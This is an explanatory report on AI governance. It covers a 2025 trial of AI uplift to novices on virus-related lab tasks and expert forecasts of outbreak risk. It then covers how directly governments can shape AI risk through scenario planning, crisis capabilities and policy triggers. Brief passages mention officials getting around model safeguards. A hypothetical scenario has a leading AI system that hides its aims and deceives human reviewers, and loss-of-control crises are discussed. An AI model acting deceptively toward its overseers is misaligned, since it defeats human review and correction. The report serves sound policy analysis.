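Written tests measure a model's knowledge, but a novice also has to understand its advice and carry it out. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit organisation Active Site tested how much AI helps novices do this (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The organisation randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, which ran without their usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus.

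Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, and the result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

Other results favoured AI. The AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group did. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

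Participants did not find the models especially helpful. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell during the trial. This may be because people with no laboratory experience cannot easily tell when a model's advice is wrong.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attacker's work, because it supplied a working laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. It may also have understated what AI can do. A co-author writing for METR (2026) points out that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

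### How well forecasters predicted the result

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
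| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. That ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. But all the groups overestimated AI's effect, which is a reason to suspect that the experts in the earlier study did too. Those experts also expected AI to take longer to pass the written test than it did. The two errors would push their risk estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

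Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest revision was reasonable, because the trial covered only novices and the models available in one summer, while the forecast also included laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people.

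The answers also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may have followed the group.

The forecasters also said their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study. But they did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

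### Evidence since the trial

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often been wrong. By 2026, models' advice had become more accurate. The participants were therefore held back partly by model errors that developers have since reduced, and not only by their own lack of practical skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection in any case.

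EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models answered biology questions better but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make known weapons. It based this judgement on its own tests, not on what people achieved in a laboratory, but the judgement suggests that the 2025 trial is no longer a reliable guide to current models.

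Trained people may be a more urgent concern than novices. In September Anthropic also reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the conversations. A trial of novices cannot measure how much AI helps such scientists, and METR's author expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

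In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked more broadly about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. For smaller disasters, forecasters most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, and less often expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

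Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would provide better evidence than another survey. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. A METR author therefore proposes running a trial about every six months, not tied to any one model's release. If a trial showed that a closed model needed stronger safeguards, the developer could still add them after release.

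## Which factors policy can move most directly

A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a closed model within weeks, but two rival states may need years to agree on how to inspect each other's data centres. A government with limited money and staff needs to know which of the six factors it can change itself, and how soon.

### Five tests of directness

Five questions show how directly a government can move a factor:

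- Can it act alone, or does it need the consent of other states?
- How soon after the decision does the factor change?
- How many steps lie between the policy tool and the factor?
- Can the government check whether people comply?
- Can it undo a mistake?

The number of steps matters because any of them can fail. If each step works 80% of the time, a tool that needs four steps works 41% of the time. A licence condition acts in one step, but a grant for safety research works only if the research produces a finding, developers adopt it, and it works on their next model.

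A less direct policy tool can be worth more than a direct one, even if it is less likely to work. Suppose a domestic audit rule has a 90% chance of working and would cut some risk by 3%, while a treaty has a 10% chance of working and would cut the same risk by half. The expected reduction is 2.7% for the rule and 5% for the treaty, so the treaty is worth more if the two cost about the same.

| Factor | Can one government act alone? | How soon does it change? | Steps | Can it check compliance? | Can it undo a mistake? |
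|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes, at home | Days for licensed uses, years for chatbots | One for a licence | Well for licensed uses, poorly for private ones | Usually |
| Safety measures | Yes, for companies that sell in its market | Months for published plans, longer for model behaviour | Two or more | Documents easily, behaviour only partly | Mostly, by changing the rule |
| Access | For closed models, mainly the developer's home state | Days for a closed model | One | Well for closed models, hardly for published weights | A block yes, a release of weights no |
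| Ownership | Yes, for domestic companies | Months to stop a merger, years to change existing control | One for a merger ban, several for a tax | Well, through accounts and share registers | A tax yes, a break-up hardly |
| Capability | Mainly states that host developers or control chips | Months to years | Several | Partly, for large training runs | A limit yes, a discovery no |
| Geopolitics | It can worsen relations alone but not repair them | Days to worsen, years to repair | Several | Partly for chips, poorly for military software | Slowly |

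### Where the expected order fails

As a first guess, policy can change use and safety duties soonest, then access (but only before a release), ownership, capability and finally geopolitics. The cases from 2026 support much, but not all, of this order.

California could restrict Waymo's cars with one order because it already licensed them, whereas the states that object to ChatGPT have had to sue. Policy can therefore change use more directly than the other factors only where a regulator already controls who may carry out an activity, as in transport, medicine and banking.

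Safety requirements change companies' documents sooner than they change their models, and regulators often depend on companies to report their own failures. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But OpenAI did not report one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason. If so, defining the requirement more clearly might help more than raising the fine.

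A government can restrict access to a closed model even after its release. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). After a review, the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after they began (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models, which would not have been true if it had published their weights.

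Governments can only slowly change who already controls a company, but they can quickly stop a change of control, as with Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm. A windfall tax is also quick, but it redistributes income without changing who controls the company.

Capability is hard to control, even for a state that hosts the developers. Many rules apply to models whose initial training run exceeds a certain size. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers have turned to other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering, so these rules cover less of what makes a model capable. A cap on a company's total compute would be harder to avoid, but no government has publicly imposed one on its own developers.

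A government can do geopolitical damage on its own but needs other governments' consent to repair it. The United States tightened its chip rules in November without China's agreement. The incident channel between the two countries exists only because both presidents wanted it, and it will work only if both sides use it.

The evidence therefore suggests a slightly different order, in which policy can move licensed uses most directly, followed by access to closed models, safety duties, ownership, capability and geopolitics. Access ranks this high only for the state where the developer is based.

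### How the order differs between governments

| Government | Can change most directly | Can change slowly or in part | Depends mainly on others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Access to American closed models, other countries' supply of chips, licensed uses | Safety duties, ownership, its own developers' capability | Chinese developers' conduct, lasting cooperation |
| China | Use and access at home, what its developers release | Safety duties, ownership, capability | The most advanced chips, access to American models |
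| EU | Safety duties for companies that sell there, high-risk uses | Ownership, through competition law | Frontier models, most AI chips |
| UK | Public services' use of AI, licensed uses, defences against attack | Safety research, competition | Frontier models, chips, most decisions about release |

The US president can use export law within days, but a general safety law has to pass Congress. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on AI innovation and security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). California and New York had already passed safety laws by then, so the first American safety duties came from individual states.

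China hosts its own leading developers and has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since August 2023. It can therefore quickly change how AI is used and who has access to it within the country, but it can't do the same for weights that Chinese companies have already published.

The EU can impose duties on any company that wants to sell there, but it has much less influence over a developer that keeps a model out of Europe.

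The UK has the least control of the four. A British company that had built a service on Fable 5 in June would have lost it within days, and no British minister could have restored it. In its first scenario report, the Government Office for Science warned against overstating the influence of any single government. The UK can most directly influence how its hospitals, councils and regulated industries use AI, and how well they cope when it fails.

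### Planning without a forecast

A policy tool that acts directly on a factor can be the wrong choice if the future differs from what officials expect. The Government Office for Science recommends several exercises that do not depend on a forecast.

In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards, separating what they control from what they can only influence. Suppose the aim is that by 2030 every hospital can install an urgent security fix within 14 weeks. By 2029, hospitals would have to replace any equipment that cannot be updated. They would need to find the money by 2027 and list all their equipment before that. The government controls much of the budget and can put pressure on equipment makers, but it has no say over when an open model with strong hacking capabilities appears. The plan starts with an inventory, a step officials might have missed if they had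 worked forwards from today's priorities.

Stress-testing a policy means checking how it would perform in several different futures. The UK's health department took advanced AI as given, a sensible approach for a department with little influence over capability. It asked how deeply the health system should use AI, whether the UK should build or buy it, and whether hospitals might become locked in to one supplier. It then tested its versions of the scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

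Robust decision making extends stress-testing from a few futures to hundreds or thousands. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out such methods in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The aim is to make better decisions rather than better predictions, as Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. The process has four steps:

1. Officials and the people affected agree on the goals, the options and what is uncertain.
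2. Analysts use a computer model to run each option under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Officials decide whether fixing those weaknesses is worth the cost, and repeat the process with a revised plan.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how this changed a water plan in Southern California. The original plan, from 2005, ignored climate change. Analysts tested it against 200 possible futures, and in about 120 its total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. These failures occurred when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, noticeably less of the rain reached underground reserves, and the climate reduced imported water more than expected, all at the same time. Most of the improvement came from committing to check every five years whether supply was keeping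 up with demand, and to act if it was not, which cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to invest early in recycling and storage, which cut them to 25.

The method can also expose a hidden assumption. In 2007 the US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied this and 16 other assumptions, and found that the insurance saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. Plans for AI could contain similar assumptions, such as that a government would let a failing AI supplier go bankrupt.

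Nobody seems to have done this kind of computer modelling for AI policy yet, according to the LessWrong post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* (2026). Water engineers have well-tested models of how rain becomes groundwater, but there is no equivalent for AI's effects on society. AI also changes too fast for a review every five years to be enough.

### One policy in five futures

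Under a hypothetical UK rule, a public service such as a hospital or tax office could let an AI agent make important decisions only if human reviewers catch at least 80% of errors planted among real cases and the service can operate for 30 days without its AI supplier. The UK could adopt this rule on its own and measure compliance with both conditions.

| Scenario | How the rule performs | What officials might change |
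|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Adds little, because most organisations already restrict agents | Exempt low-risk tasks, so that the rule does not hold back useful AI |
| Open Frontier | Very useful, because attacks and rogue systems interrupt services | Extend the 30-day condition to private operators of infrastructure |
| Augmented Growth | Works well, because people still review most tasks, though many cannot do their jobs when AI fails | Have staff practise working without AI |
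| Transformation Economy | Expensive, because AI costs far less than staff and tax revenue is falling | Keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if it is 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | The review test fails, because people approve advice they barely understand and the leading system hides its aims | Keep agents out of the most critical systems altogether |

The 30-day condition is more reliable than the review test. It would have covered the 18 days in June when Fable 5 was unavailable. A reviewer who can spot the mistakes planted in the review test may still miss deliberate deception, so a good score in Take-Off would be falsely reassuring.

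Officials can then add shocks. GO-Science suggests asking what happens if a policy that should work fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected occurs. For example, reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, AI prices might rise after years of falling, or the US government might block foreign access for six months instead of 18 days.

To compare options without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, analysts can calculate regret:

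*Regret = cost of an option in a given future − cost of the best option in that future*

The costs below are invented figures, in billions of pounds. They include the damage from failures and the expense of the rule. Regret is in brackets.

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 (0) | 9 (6) | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 10 (2) | 6 |
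| Fixed rule | 4 (3) | 3 (0) | 4 (2) | 7 (3) | 8 (0) | 3 |
| Rule with a yearly review | 2 (1) | 4 (1) | 2 (0) | 5 (1) | 8 (0) | 1 |

The rule with a yearly review is the cheapest option in only two of the five futures, and in one of those it ties, but it never costs over £1 billion more than the cheapest option. Analysts can also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer another option. For example, a minister who thinks only Slow Burn and Open Frontier are possible should choose to have no rule only if she puts the chance of Open Frontier below one in six. Colleagues who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is above one in six.

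### What a government needs to be able to do in a crisis

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to emergencies. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

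The researchers wrote just under 30 crisis scenarios about loss of control, concentrated power, biology and cyberattacks. To vary them, they combined opposites, such as intended or unintended harm and concentrated or widespread access. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action that a government can take on a particular target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each scenario they asked:

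- Does the crisis call for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would it do?

Only 13 of the 65 capabilities were rated, each at most twice, and these were then ranked under five decision rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many futures without severe side effects. The other four count only capabilities that, respectively, can change the outcome of a crisis, do little harm, have no substitute, and have no substitute in the very worst cases.

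Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

Governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in most cases. The gaps were largest for loss of control, where 62% of scenario-capability pairings called for something a government could not improvise, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

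Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative. They made the ratings themselves, another team might have chosen different scenarios, and the method measures what a crisis demands rather than what governments actually have. Their scenarios also fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The five rules agree partly because of how they are designed. Under four of them, a capability counts even if it helps only partly, which favours broad activities such as coordination.

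Two of their recommendations are still easy to support: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking now which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. Both cost little, and a government can do most of the work alone. Joint international action ranked just as high under most rules, but it is among the least direct measures because other states have to agree to it.

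### Which events should trigger which policies

Policymakers who have prepared still have to decide when to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of AGI forecasts by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues that RAND published in April 2026, recommends matching each kind of policy to the evidence that matters for it. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

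| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before release | A model can be dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | These take years and suffer if funding stops and starts |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Officials can measure these effects and adjust their response |

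The recommendation for workers has a weakness that the review itself acknowledges. Benefits and retraining programmes take years to build, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will be late:

*Latest starting date = date of the harm − time needed to respond*

In Transformation Economy, the large job losses begin in 2029. If a new benefits system takes three years to build, a government that started in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, perhaps after many people had lost their jobs. Governments can prepare the system early and wait for evidence before paying out.

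Sarma and colleagues also suggest developments that should make governments rethink their plans, including AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. By June there were early signs of agents handling week-long tasks, so the first development may be close or may already have happened. The second is harder to judge because OpenAI's figure of 46% covers only tasks of two to four hours that staff chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure how much of the company's research is automated.

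But the review advises against trip wires that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and many supposedly difficult tests without a dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what the results meant. An automatic rule might react to a misleading test or miss a danger nobody had thought to measure. A sensible compromise is to trigger a policy review automatically and leave the decision to people. Officials who decided not to act would then have to explain why in public.

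The review also covers the downsides of acting too soon. Early spending on testing and expertise remains useful even if powerful AI arrives late, but strict rules may discourage open development, delay defensive uses and favour large companies that can afford lawyers. These downsides are hard to measure because they include products that developers never built.

### Acting too early or too late

Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma* explains that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, is hard to inspect, spreads across many industries and can cause failures that cascade.

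There is good evidence for both sides of the dilemma between acting early and acting late. Leicht recalls in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, and the technology then changed. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have had the same problem with its compute thresholds. Acting late can make changes slow to carry out. The House committee chairs who want to remove Chinese models from sensitive American systems, for example, expect replacing them to take years.

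Policymakers can write rules that depend less on the technology. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. A duty to manage risks across the whole company still applies when training methods change, and it can cover models that the company uses only internally. This approach would miss a small developer that built something dangerous cheaply, so it works best while frontier models remain expensive to build.

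Governments can also prepare to regulate AI without doing so yet. Bullock (2026) rejects both leaving AI developers alone and stopping them until they can prove their systems are safe. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding heavy rules now while giving governments the information and legal authority to act later. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes.

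These proposals suit the uncertainty well, but they depend on governments learning about problems in time. The unreported RubyGems incident suggests that governments may not. Waiting can also remove options, since nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the harm would be permanent and the government can easily reverse its decision. The 18-day suspension in June roughly met that standard, although customers lost a service they had just started using.

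### Easy measures and companies that leave

Governments may choose direct measures because they produce quick results, and neglect measures that matter more. A minister can open a training centre before the next election, but an inspection agreement with China might take ten years and then fail.

The Government Office for Science identified three low-regret actions, which would help in all of its first scenarios: reducing bias in AI systems, improving AI skills and awareness, and strengthening international collaboration. A government can make progress on bias and skills at home, so it may be tempted to work on those and postpone collaboration. Low-regret actions also don't necessarily bring large benefits, since no amount of training at home would stop an attack from abroad.

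GO-Science left open how freely people should be able to obtain powerful models, how fast development should go and who should benefit, because each choice involves a trade-off. A government that acted only on the low-regret list would avoid these decisions. To guard against this, it could reserve some staff and money for important but indirect work, and judge that work by intermediate results, such as a tested method for inspecting chips.

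Strict national rules can also push activity abroad, depending on what they cover. A company cannot avoid a rule about products sold in the EU by moving its researchers abroad. If obeying the rule costs €50 million a year and European customers bring in €1 billion of profit, the company will probably comply. A rule that covers only training inside a country is easier to avoid, because a developer can train the model elsewhere and sell it to the same customers. The country would then lose the data centre and some of its ability to inspect the work, but still face much of the risk.

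A country with a small market has less room to impose strict rules. If a rule cost a company €50 million and the company made only €20 million of profit in that country, it would do better to leave. The UK also has reason to be careful because its AI Security Institute tests unreleased American models with the companies' consent. Rules similar to the EU's or California's would add little cost for companies that already follow those, and would be less likely to endanger that access.
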